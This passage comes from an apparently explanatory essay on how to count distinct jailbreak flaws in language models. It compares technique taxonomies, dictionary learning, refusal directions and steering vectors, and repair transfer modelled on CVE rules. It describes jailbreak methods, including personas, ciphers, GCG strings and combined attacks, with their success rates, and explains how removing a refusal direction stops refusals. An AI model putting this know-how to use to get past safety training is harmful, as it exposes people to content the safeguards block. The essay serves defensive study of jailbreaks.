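The compression belongs to a family of methods called dictionary learning. In its usual form, each item is a vector x, and the primitives are the columns of a table D. For a given dictionary, the algorithm looks for weights α that minimise

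‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the item and its reconstruction from primitives. The second is the sum of the sizes of the weights, multiplied by λ. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the combination is sparse, using only a few primitives. How much of the item the reconstruction fails to capture is a natural measure of novelty.

Suppose a dictionary has three primitives (a persona, a cipher and an optimised string), represented by vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. R6, which wraps a persona around a cipher, is a weighted sum of the first two, so the dictionary reconstructs it completely and R6 contains nothing new. Suppose someone then submits a seventh report, made of 0.8 times the persona vector plus 0.6 times another vector of length 1 at right angles to all three primitives. Ignoring the penalty, the best reconstruction captures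 0.8² = 0.64 of the report's squared length and misses 0.36, so a reviewer could reasonably call the report about one-third new.

This removes the problem of where to put R6, because the count becomes the number of primitives, which is three for the six reports.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* found that sparse combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. Some of this improvement would appear even if the unseen attacks really were new, because adding entries to a dictionary while keeping the old ones can't make the best reconstruction worse. The stronger evidence is that only a few entries were needed to explain attacks the dictionary wasn't built from.

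The study also trained models on varied combinations of primitives. These models resisted unseen attacks better than models trained in the usual ways, with few false refusals, which suggests that the primitives are more than convenient descriptions.

The number of primitives still depends on how large somebody chooses to make the dictionary, so it isn't a fact about the model. A broad entry such as "misleading context" explains more attacks than a narrow one such as "fictional court transcript", so a dictionary of broad entries can be smaller. Choosing the dictionary's size plays the same role as choosing the similarity threshold in text clustering.

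### Is a new combination a new flaw?

If we count primitives, a new combination of known ones is not a new vulnerability. This is useful because if every working combination counted as new, an attacker could produce vulnerabilities almost without limit from known techniques. The 67 techniques in the FAR.AI leaderboard form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 sets of three.

But some combinations succeed on requests where each of their parts fails. One of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested combines the dictated opening, the rules against refusing and Base64. Against Claude v1.3, these techniques used separately succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the 32 requests, or at most 17 different requests in total. The combination succeeded on 21, so at least four of those requests had resisted every part. The figures for GPT-4 don't show whether this happened, because the parts succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34%,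 which add up to more than the combination's 56%.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that, in a test of 70 prompts, combining techniques raised the attack success rate on a small open OpenAI model from 14% to 71%.

Combining two techniques can produce an extra effect without exploiting an extra flaw. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal measure of danger is above 5, and a harmful request starts at 10. A persona lowers the measure by 3, and a cipher lowers it by another 3. Either one alone leaves it at 7, so the model refuses, but together they bring it down to 4, so the model complies. The combination exploits only those two weaknesses, and a developer could stop it by fixing either one.

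Alternatively, the model may have learned to handle personas and ciphers separately but not personas that speak in cipher. Safety training can't cover every combination, so such a gap is plausible, and it could be a flaw in its own right. Success rates don't distinguish the two explanations. A developer would have to train the model against each part separately and see whether the combination still worked.

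A sensible default is to treat a combination of known techniques as old unless its parts don't explain how well it works. If it works only about as well as its best part, there is no reason to count a new flaw. The four extra requests on Claude would justify a closer look, but not yet a second bounty.

### Do people agree on the labels?

Counting by technique requires different reviewers to give the same attack the same label. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether they do.

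Liu and colleagues had three people classify the prompts separately, discuss their differences, revise the categories and classify again. Zhou and colleagues also used three independent labellers who settled disagreements by discussion. This is a reasonable way to produce one careful set of labels, but it can't show how often three other people would agree on the same labels.

Even a careful set of technique labels can be applied inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues classify the SelfCipher attack under attention dilution, which has one subtype for lengthening the prompt and another for adding distracting material. Their main table gives SelfCipher only the first label, but their appendix uses it as an example of the second.

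The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues that compared GPT-5's labels with human ones. They took 91 conversations that had ended in successful jailbreaks, removed the model's last reply, and asked GPT-5 to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. They scored GPT-5 by recall, the share of the human labels that it also found.

| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without the taxonomy | Recall with the taxonomy |
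|---|---|---|
| Seven families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Second level | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third level | 0.17 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the human family labels even when given the list of families. It was much better at recognising jailbreak attempts. In a related test on the same conversations, it identified 66% as attempts without the taxonomy and 78% with it.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of matching reports. GPT-5 had to find every technique in a conversation of several turns, and most conversations had more than one. When it wasn't given the taxonomy, it answered in its own words, and the researchers then mapped those answers to their categories. A reviewer comparing two bounty reports has an easier job, and GPT-5 is far from the best model now available. The experiment also compares a model with people, so it doesn't show how well people agree with each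 other. Still, a program that rejects duplicates by technique should find out how often its own reviewers agree before refusing anyone payment.

### Sorting the six reports

Grouping the six reports by technique gives four flaws: {R1, R2}, {R3, R4}, {R5} and {R6}. R1 and R2 use the same persona. R3 and R4 both encode the request, and only R5 relies on an optimised string. R6 combines two techniques, so its set of techniques matches no other report's. A dictionary would give three, because R6 can be described as a persona plus a cipher.

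The first pair depends on treating R2's translation as a change of wording. This is reasonable if the model's safeguards work equally well in both languages. If R2 uses a language that the safety training barely covered, the translation would also count as a technique under most of the schemes. R2 would then be a combined attack like R6, and the count would rise to five.

Two ciphers can share a technique while only one of them is a usable jailbreak. GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests in the Base64 attack and 16% in ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. The result was unclear in 62% of the ROT13 cases, and Wei and colleagues say that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in that cipher. If a model learns to read a cipher it couldn't read before, that may open a new way around its safeguards.

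## Same internal cause: counting by what happens inside the model

Whether a cipher works as a jailbreak depends on what the model has learned, which can't be determined from the prompt alone. The third criterion therefore compares how jailbreaks change the model's internal computation. Two jailbreaks that switch off refusal in the same way count as exploiting the same flaw, however different their prompts look.

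### Why the cause should decide

A jailbreak's wording and technique are only indirect evidence of a flaw. In the cxxfilt experiment, crashes with hundreds of different stack hashes counted as one bug because a single mistake in the code caused them all. Under the internal criterion, jailbreaks likewise count as one vulnerability if the same flaw inside the language model causes them.

Counting by internal cause could settle cases that the first two criteria can't. A reviewer who compares texts or techniques has no reason to group R5's optimised string with R1's persona, but both may disable the same mechanism. A developer who understood that mechanism might also be able to predict which unreported jailbreaks will work.

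Some evidence suggests that very different attacks have similar internal effects. *Attention Slipping* (2025) examined GCG's optimised strings, AutoDAN's readable prompts and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The researchers hid most of each jailbreak and then restored it in steps. With all three methods, as the success rate rose, attention to the harmful request fell in the four open models they tested.

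The main practical drawback is that outsiders can't apply this criterion to closed models, and the published experiments mainly use small open ones.

### Activations and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is called an activation, and in Vicuna 7B it has 4,096 entries. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so the difference between two activations is a direction in that space.

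Researchers often use the difference of means to find the direction that corresponds to a property. They average the activations for prompts that have the property and subtract the average for prompts that lack it.

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (6, 1) and (8, 3), which average to (7, 2). Two harmless ones give (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average to (3, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0). The second number varies from request to request, perhaps with the topic, but it varies equally in both groups, so it cancels out.

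The method finds whatever differs on average between the two groups. If the harmful prompts were also longer, the direction would partly represent length. Researchers therefore test a direction by changing the model's activations along it (called steering) and watching what the model does.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones, at every layer and at each of the tokens that follow the user's request in the chat format:

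r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation for harmful requests and ν is the average for harmless ones. This gave many candidate directions per model, and they used held-out requests to choose the one whose removal did most to stop the model refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests almost unchanged.

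To remove the direction, they projected it out of each activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The vector r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. In the two-number example, r̂ is (1, 0), so an activation of (7, 2) becomes (0, 2). Activations can no longer differ along r̂, but the rest of each activation is unchanged.

Removing the refusal direction at every layer sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked that adding and removing it had the expected effects.

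Even if one direction controls refusal, jailbreaks may not all work by suppressing it. Arditi and colleagues found an optimised string that strongly suppressed the direction, but they studied only one string on one model. Their main result shows that suppressing the direction is enough to stop refusals. It doesn't show that every jailbreak suppresses the direction, or that jailbreaks which suppress it do so in the same way or for the same reason.

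### A vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball and colleagues studied the jailbreaks directly. They paired each of their 352 harmful requests with a version that used a given type of jailbreak, and averaged the change in activations:

v = (1/|D|) Σ (a_jail − a_base)

Here a_jail and a_base are the activations with and without the jailbreak, |D| is the number of pairs, and v is the jailbreak vector for that type. Because both prompts in a pair make the same request, most of the topic's effect on the activations should cancel out.

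The study took activations from a middle layer of Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, at the last token of the instruction. It built vectors mainly for the types of jailbreak that worked reasonably well, which left 12 to 14 of the 25 types per model.

They first plotted each change in activations along the two directions in which the changes varied most. The changes formed clusters that matched the types of jailbreak. Even the GCG attacks clustered together, although each used a different meaningless string. In the two Vicuna models, some related types, such as different personas, were also close to each other. This pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

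The vectors also resembled one another. Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near 0.

In the steering test, Ball and colleagues checked whether one type's vector could block another type's attacks. For each type, they took 20 successful attacks that they hadn't used to build its vector, so the starting success rate was 100%. They reran these attacks while subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and included a random vector of that length as a control. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked, averaged over all types, for four of the jailbreak vectors and the control.

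| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil confidant" persona | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| Restrictions on writing style | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GCG string | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not built |
| Titled encyclopedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

The most striking result came from the GCG vector, which stopped all 700 attacks of other types on the three models where Ball and colleagues built it. Those attacks included personas, fiction and requests split into pieces, none of which resemble GCG's meaningless strings. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and vectors built from attacks with one cause also worked on attacks with the other.

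### What the pairwise results add

Results differ somewhat between pairs of types, which the averages obscure. They barely differ on Qwen, where only two of 2,880 attacks still worked across all 144 combinations of vector and attack type. Results on the other models vary more from pair to pair.

On Vicuna 13B, the encyclopedia vector failed to stop seven of the 20 attacks that used a persona called AIM, but the AIM vector stopped all 20 encyclopedia attacks. So "A's vector stops B" isn't symmetric, and it can't sort reports into groups as it stands.

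One remedy is to count two jailbreak types as a match only if each one's vector stops every attack of the other. On Vicuna 13B, AIM then matches GCG, and GCG matches a jailbreak that forces the answer into a data format called JSON. But AIM doesn't match the JSON jailbreak, because AIM's vector left a quarter of the JSON attacks working. Matching is therefore not transitive under this rule, just as it wasn't for R1, R6 and R3 under Timm and colleagues' similarity score.

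A looser rule avoids this. If each vector only has to stop at least half of the other type's attacks, every pair matches on Qwen and both Vicuna models, which gives one group per model. On MPT, one pair doesn't match, because one of the two encyclopedia vectors left 55% of the writing-style attacks working. Those two types each match many others, so they would still be linked indirectly.

The individual figures are imprecise, because each is based on 20 attacks and a single success moves it by five points. The broad pattern, that nearly every jailbreak vector stopped most attacks of nearly every type, is more reliable. Still, the internal criterion needs a threshold, as text matching does.

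### Many flaws or one, from the same data

Clustering the activations separates the types of jailbreak, but steering with the vectors groups them together. A reviewer studying Vicuna 13B could therefore report as many as 13 flaws by counting clusters, or a single flaw by relying on steering.

These results are compatible. Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a part that all types share, s, and a part of its own, u:

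v₁ = s + u₁ and v₂ = s + u₂

If all the parts are at right angles and the vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity between v₁ and v₂ is the squared length of s. A similarity of 0.5 then means half of each vector's squared length is shared and half is specific to the type.

Now suppose an attack of the second type moves an activation from a to a + s + u₂. Subtracting the first type's vector gives

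a + s + u₂ − (s + u₁) = a + u₂ − u₁

The shared part is gone, but both specific parts remain. If s is why the model stopped refusing, the model will start refusing again, regardless of u₁ and u₂. A clustering algorithm can still separate the types because it also uses u₁ and u₂. Real vectors won't divide this neatly, but the example shows how the same measurements can support both counts.

To choose between them, we have to decide which part of the change matters. A persona and a writing-style rule affect a model differently because the model has to play a character in one case and follow a rule in the other, but those differences may have nothing to do with safety. The flaw is whatever lets the jailbreak work, so it is better to count by the part of the change that affects refusal than by the whole change. This favours steering, provided that the shared part is what causes the jailbreaks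 to work.

Such plots can also mislead, because two axes discard most of the information in an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted activations from Llama 2 7B at three depths. Successful jailbreaks started near harmless requests and moved gradually towards harmful ones. The paper takes this smooth movement as a sign that jailbreaks exploit the model's normal processing of meaning and don't trigger discrete failures, though separate causes could look like one smooth path in a two-axis plot.

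### Would the model have refused anything?

One objection to the steering results is that subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model towards refusal, whatever the user asked. If so, it would stop every kind of jailbreak, and the results would not show whether the jailbreaks share a cause.

The natural check is to subtract the jailbreak vectors while the model answers harmless requests, but Ball and colleagues report no such test. They did steer harmless requests with a separate vector, which they built by comparing harmful questions with harmless ones. With this vector added, Vicuna 13B declined to say where to find online communities about gardening. So steering can cause false refusals in these models, but it isn't known how many the jailbreak vectors would cause.

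The random control rules out one version of the objection, that any disturbance of this size would stop the attacks. More than half of the attacks still worked with a random vector, and some of the others failed only because the output was broken. In many of the persona attacks, for instance, Qwen produced only a fragment of text, whereas jailbreak vectors usually led to a clear refusal. But a random vector doesn't particularly tend to cause refusals, so this control can't show whether the jailbreak vectors do more than cause them.

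Ball and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. When they added jailbreak vectors to harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, Vicuna 13B complied with 34% to 83% of them, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for the random vector. This shows that the vectors capture something that makes jailbreaks succeed, but it doesn't answer the objection. If each vector is partly the refusal direction reversed, adding it will suppress refusal and subtracting it will cause refusal. The vectors might then have in common only that they make the model less likely to refuse, which is true of any successful jailbreak by definition.

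A result in the appendix strengthens this worry. Ball and colleagues built a vector from requests that were only translated into Italian. On Qwen, translation succeeds as a jailbreak just 0.85% of the time, yet subtracting its vector stopped about 96% of the other types' attacks, compared with 39% for the random vector. The Italian vector was weaker on Vicuna 13B, where it stopped 64%, compared with 34% for the random one.

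Perhaps translation has a weaker form of the same effect as real jailbreaks, and scaling the vectors to equal length magnified it. Or perhaps subtracting almost any difference between an altered request and a plain one makes the request seem more clearly harmful. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Either way, if a vector from one jailbreak stops another, that is only weak evidence that the two share a flaw, because the Italian vector also stops jailbreaks on Qwen, even though it comes from prompts that almost never worked.

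### Eleven kinds of refusal, one effect

The best evidence for the objection comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. The categories included requests that were dangerous, were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated the model as if it had a body.

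Cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, the same range Ball and colleagues found for jailbreak vectors. The directions also fell into two broad clusters, one for safety and policy and the other for missing abilities or information. But adding almost any of the 11 had the same effect. Gemma 2 9B then refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers had chosen the test requests so that the model refused half of each kind before steering.

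The directions mostly changed how the model refused. One made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say that it didn't understand.

The 11 kinds of refusal share a cause only at the last step, where the model declines to answer. A reviewer who used steering to decide whether refusals have the same cause would conclude that all 11 do, which seems wrong for a request to help with a crime and a question with half its words missing.

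On Gemma, however, removing the direction from any single category made the model comply with at most 14% of the requests it had refused. Removing one direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 81%. So the categories share something, but the direction from a single category doesn't capture it well enough to remove it.

Joad and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features from a very large set. This is a form of dictionary learning, which *Adversarial Déjà Vu* applied to attack skills instead of activations. They found a small core of features that the categories shared and a larger number that appeared in only one or a few categories. This resembles the division into s and u, and it suggests why adding a direction can hide real differences.

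### Later experiments that checked harmless use

More recent work has done some of the checks missing from the 2024 experiment. The results weaken the objection without disposing of it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) also compared the same request with and without a jailbreak, but used learned features. They looked only at the tokens of the harmful request and identified which features changed when a jailbreak surrounded it. They selected features using five types of jailbreak and tested them on other jailbreaks, including attacks that rewrite the whole request and PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model.

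The features from the five attack types also made the new attacks less successful on all four models tested. To check for side effects, Assogba and colleagues tracked the models' general knowledge, ability to follow instructions and fluency. Their method balanced safety and usefulness better than subtracting a plain vector, which is close to what Ball and colleagues did. When they used the plain vector against the new attacks, Llama 3.1 8B became far less useful. This suggests that plain jailbreak vectors contain a good deal besides the cause of the jailbreak.

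Their own method also had a drawback. As the models became safer, their ability to follow instructions fell roughly linearly. None of the three measures counts false refusals directly, so a model could do well on them and still refuse harmless questions about chemistry.

The method often needed tens or hundreds of features, but this is not necessarily evidence against a single cause. Once someone has chosen the features and the strength, the whole intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector. The number of features also depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the activation, so it is no better as a count of flaws than the number of entries in a dictionary of techniques. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, restored refusal on a Llama model with about six feature changes per jailbreak, but they argue that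 different jailbreaks may need different changes.

The clearest answer to the objection comes from models that accept images. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests that models refuse less often when an image accompanies them. For each combination of three datasets and three kinds of image, they computed a jailbreak direction by subtracting the average activation of refused requests from that of successful jailbreaks. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, a small open model, the cosine similarities between the nine directions were all above 0.7.

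Their defence measures how far the image moves the activation along this direction. If the movement exceeds a threshold, the defence removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. Harmless inputs barely move the activation along the direction, so the defence seldom changes them. With a direction from one dataset, it cut the success rates of five other attacks on LLaVA, including one that uses Base64, from 64–85% to 9–15%. The model's scores on two tests of ordinary use didn't change, and its score on a third fell by half a point out of 32.

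So a defence can block several types of attack without making the model refuse everything. This doesn't quite establish a common cause, because the direction comes from comparing successful attacks with failed ones. The comparison will pick out what the successes have in common even if they had different causes, and that could again be the last step before the model answers. The defence also doesn't work on text-only jailbreaks.

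Results for text models are mixed. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), an intervention on internal activations stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors increased false refusals, although it tested steering as a general way to control models, not to group jailbreaks. A steering test of whether two jailbreaks are the same should check both that a vector derived from one jailbreak stops the other and that it leaves answers to harmless requests intact.

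### The six reports as one group

If we use steering as the test, the jailbreaks in all six reports exploit one flaw. The evidence is strongest for R1 and R5, because Ball and colleagues tested personas and optimised strings directly and found that the steering vector from each type stopped nearly all attacks of the other type. R2 uses R1's persona in another language, so it probably belongs with them.

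The ciphers are less certain because Ball and colleagues left the Base64 and ROT13 attacks out of the collection they used. The nearest type they tested splits the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, and its vector stopped every attack on both Vicuna models. It is a reasonable guess that R3 and R4 would behave similarly, and so would R6, which only combines a persona with a cipher.

The vectors also describe only the main model, so they would not show it if a cipher also got past a classifier. For the main model alone, the internal criterion gives a count of one: {R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R6}.

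## Same repair: counting by what one fix closes

Under the repair criterion, two jailbreaks are the same flaw if a developer can't fix one without fixing the other. The criterion comes from software security, where people have been counting vulnerabilities for much longer. It suits developers, who mostly want to know how many repairs to make.

### The rule in software security

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program runs an international catalogue of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has an identifier, so suppliers, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one. Many organisations assign these identifiers, including software suppliers, researchers and bug bounty providers, so they need a shared rule for what counts as one vulnerability.

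In early 2016, that rule still relied on the type of vulnerability. According to *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the systems engineering institute HSSEDI prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, bugs of different types got separate identifiers, while two bugs of the same type in the same version of a program shared one. A type combined the method of attack with the mistake that made the attack possible.

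The security community had never agreed on how to define a type. It could mean the cause, the impact or the method of attack, and analysts had to do a lot of research to settle it. HSSEDI's example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than fits there. It once seemed natural for CVE to count many overflows as one, because the developer had made a single conceptual error in not expecting long input. By 2016, people might instead see an overflow as the result of some unrelated coding mistake. Jailbreak taxonomies differ in much the same way on what an encoded request has in common with a translated one.

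HSSEDI proposed asking whether a developer could fix each vulnerability independently. If so, each gets its own identifier. If not, or if the answer is unclear, the group shares one. HSSEDI expected this to cut processing time by about 10%, but also to leave less technical detail in the catalogue.

The proposal became the rule, and the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, a page last updated in January 2018, added a clarification. The test is whether a supplier could fix one bug alone, whether or not it actually did, so five bugs that pass the test still count as five when one update fixes them all. Developers often train a model or classifier against many jailbreaks at once, and by the same reasoning, that doesn't make the jailbreaks a single flaw.

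The current version of the rule is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, approved in August. Under rule 4.1.9, organisations are to consider whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. Rule 4.1.10 covers conditions that depend on each other, such as a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps around to a small one. If the program uses that small number to decide how much memory to reserve, it reserves too little and then writes past the end. The two mistakes count as one vulnerability because the second does no harm without the first.

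R6, which wraps R1's persona around R3's cipher, is a similar case if it needs both parts to work. Rule 4.1.10 would then allow at most one identifier for the combination. If the developer has already repaired the persona or the cipher, R6 needs no identifier of its own, because either repair stops it. This avoids the problem R6 caused for similarity scores, because a reviewer only has to decide whether an existing repair closes R6, not whether it is more like R1 or R3. R1 and R3 remain separate because repairing the persona leaves the plain cipher working.

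The repair has to block the persona itself, though. If it only teaches the model to judge the request underneath the persona, R6 may still work, because that request is in cipher.

These rules apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. Another CVE rule, about bypassing imperfect defences, may exclude many jailbreaks from the catalogue.

### Repair transfer

A programmer can often tell from the code whether one change would fix two bugs. Nobody can yet read a language model that way, so developers have to find out by experiment. They repair the model using examples of one jailbreak and then measure how well another still works.

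For two types of jailbreak, i and j, the repair transfer from i to j is

T(i → j) = 1 − s′ⱼ / sⱼ

Here sⱼ is j's attack success rate before the repair, and s′ⱼ is the rate after a repair built only from examples of i. If a repair built from personas cuts the success rate of ciphers from 40% to 30%, the transfer is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. A transfer of 1 means the repair closes j completely, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it made j work better. We can call i and j the same flaw if transfer is high in both directions.

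Both directions matter because transfer can be one-way. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in any fictional setting. This would probably stop R1's persona, since a persona is a kind of fiction, but a repair built from R1's persona might do nothing about film scripts. The developer learns to repair fiction first. However, one-way transfer only orders jailbreaks from broader to narrower and doesn't sort them into groups.

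Requiring high transfer both ways makes the relation symmetric but, as with steering, not necessarily transitive. An alternative is to count the repairs in the smallest set that closes every report, instead of counting groups. R6 then causes no problem, because the set will already include a repair that closes it.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that a repair that refuses everything has a transfer of 1 to every jailbreak. This happens in practice, as *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found when it tested several defences on five open models. One defence was ordinary retraining on 30 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests paired with normal answers. On DeepSeek 7B, it cut the average success rate of nine kinds of harmful prompt from 38% to 0.8%, a transfer of 0.98, even though six of the nine kinds were not in the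 training examples. But the retrained model gave helpful answers to only 14% of ordinary harmless requests, down from 99%.

If we judged by transfer alone, we would count all nine kinds of prompt as exploiting one flaw. Comparisons of transfer therefore have to hold false refusals roughly constant. The same applies to classifiers, because a developer can close many jailbreaks at once by widening a safety margin like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5.

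### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on repairing jailbreaks from a few examples. They doubted that anyone could build a model that resists every jailbreak, so they asked how quickly a developer could block a new one after seeing it.

They used six attack strategies and held back a variant of each to see whether the repair would also stop an attacker who adapted the method.

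| Strategy | Attack used for the repair | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
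| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two ways | Uses Morse code |

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens prompts. One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues used another language model to generate more attacks like it, a step they call proliferation. The model summarised the strategy behind the example, then wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

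They compared five defences, all of which used the look-alikes:

- Pattern filters block any prompt that matches text patterns written by a language model.
- An embedding classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- A few-shot guard shows Llama Guard the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt.
- A defence prompt adds a reminder to the user's message, such as an instruction to consider the request carefully.
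- Guard fine-tuning retrains Llama Guard on the attacks and on harmless prompts.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Much of the improvement came from the look-alikes. Without any, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the guard trained on all of them.

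To limit false refusals, Peng and colleagues also adjusted the retrained guard's threshold so that the system refused as often on the training data as before. Refusals of harmless prompts from real chat logs then rose only slightly. They warn that this result may be optimistic because the guard had trained on other prompts from the same logs.

These results are impressive for developers, but they don't show whether the six strategies exploit six flaws or one. Peng and colleagues trained each guard on all the strategies together, so we can't tell how well a guard trained only on ciphers would have worked against Crescendo. Their breakdown by strategy shows only how well the combined repair worked against each one. One retrained guard stopped all six strategies, but that isn't evidence of a single flaw, because one repair can fix several flaws at once, just as one software update can fix five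 bugs.

The results are more informative about variants. If a repair built from two ciphers also stops Morse code, it makes sense to count the ciphers as one flaw. But the unseen variant of PAIR adds translation, misspellings and random characters, and the ReNeLLM attacks in the training set already used all three. Crescendo's variant encodes its messages, and the guard had trained on encoded requests too. Some of the 93.6% may therefore be transfer between strategies, which the experiment can't separate from transfer within them.

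### Training on one attack and testing on another

To measure transfer between strategies, researchers have to build each repair from one kind of attack. Obidov and colleagues did this with their own method, AttentionSwitch, which acts on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from. A model has hundreds of heads or more. AttentionSwitch learns to turn the output of a fifth of them up or down depending on the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

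In one experiment, they trained it separately on three kinds of harmful prompt: jailbreaks written by people, GCG's optimised strings, and plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. Each version used 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless ones. They then tested each version on 235 new prompts of every kind. Putting their success rates into the formula gives the following transfers.

| Model | Human-written → GCG | GCG → human-written | Plain → GCG | Plain → human-written |
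|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Transfer is high in both directions on all five models, but it is always higher from human-written jailbreaks to GCG. If "the same flaw" requires a transfer of at least 0.9 both ways, the two kinds of attack exploit one flaw on Vicuna and Gemma and two flaws on the other three models. A threshold of 0.75 would count them as one flaw on every model. Some of these figures rest on small numbers. On Gemma, GCG succeeded on only 20 of the 235 prompts even before the repair.

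A repair built from plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, still closed most of both the GCG and the human-written jailbreaks. On human-written jailbreaks it averaged 0.88, slightly better than the 0.86 for the repair built from GCG. GCG's transfer to human-written jailbreaks is therefore no evidence that the two share a flaw, since 15 ordinary harmful requests worked just as well. Transfer in the other direction looks more promising as evidence, because the repair built from human-written jailbreaks averaged 0.96 on GCG, compared with 0.81 for the one built from plain requests.

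The Italian vector raised the same problem for steering. A test of whether two jailbreaks share a repair needs a control, and a repair built from plain harmful requests is a good one. If the control closes the second jailbreak as well as the repair built from the first jailbreak does, the first jailbreak's repair has probably made the model more inclined to refuse harmful requests in general.

False refusals increased too little to account for the results. The unrepaired models rejected an average of 8.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the repairs raised this to between 10.3% and 11.4%. Ordinary retraining caused a much larger increase.

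### Old prompts and new attacks

The figures above come from attacks that researchers had prepared before the repair. A real attacker would notice that a prompt had stopped working and try to change it. Obidov and colleagues tested this by rerunning PAIR and GCG directly against models they had repaired with plain harmful requests.

The repair blocked nearly all the prompts that PAIR had already found, but PAIR recovered much of its success by finding new ones. Across the five models, the average transfer from plain requests to PAIR was 0.89 for the old prompts and 0.61 for the new ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.24.

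When a supplier's fix turns out to be incomplete, CVE rules let organisations treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep it under the existing identifier. For jailbreaks, keeping the existing identifier seems better. If the same method works again after a little more searching, the developer hasn't closed the flaw, and counting each new prompt separately would credit the developer with more fixed flaws for making incomplete repairs. The success rate after the repair, s′ⱼ, should therefore come from attacks remade against the repaired model.

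### How far repairs reach

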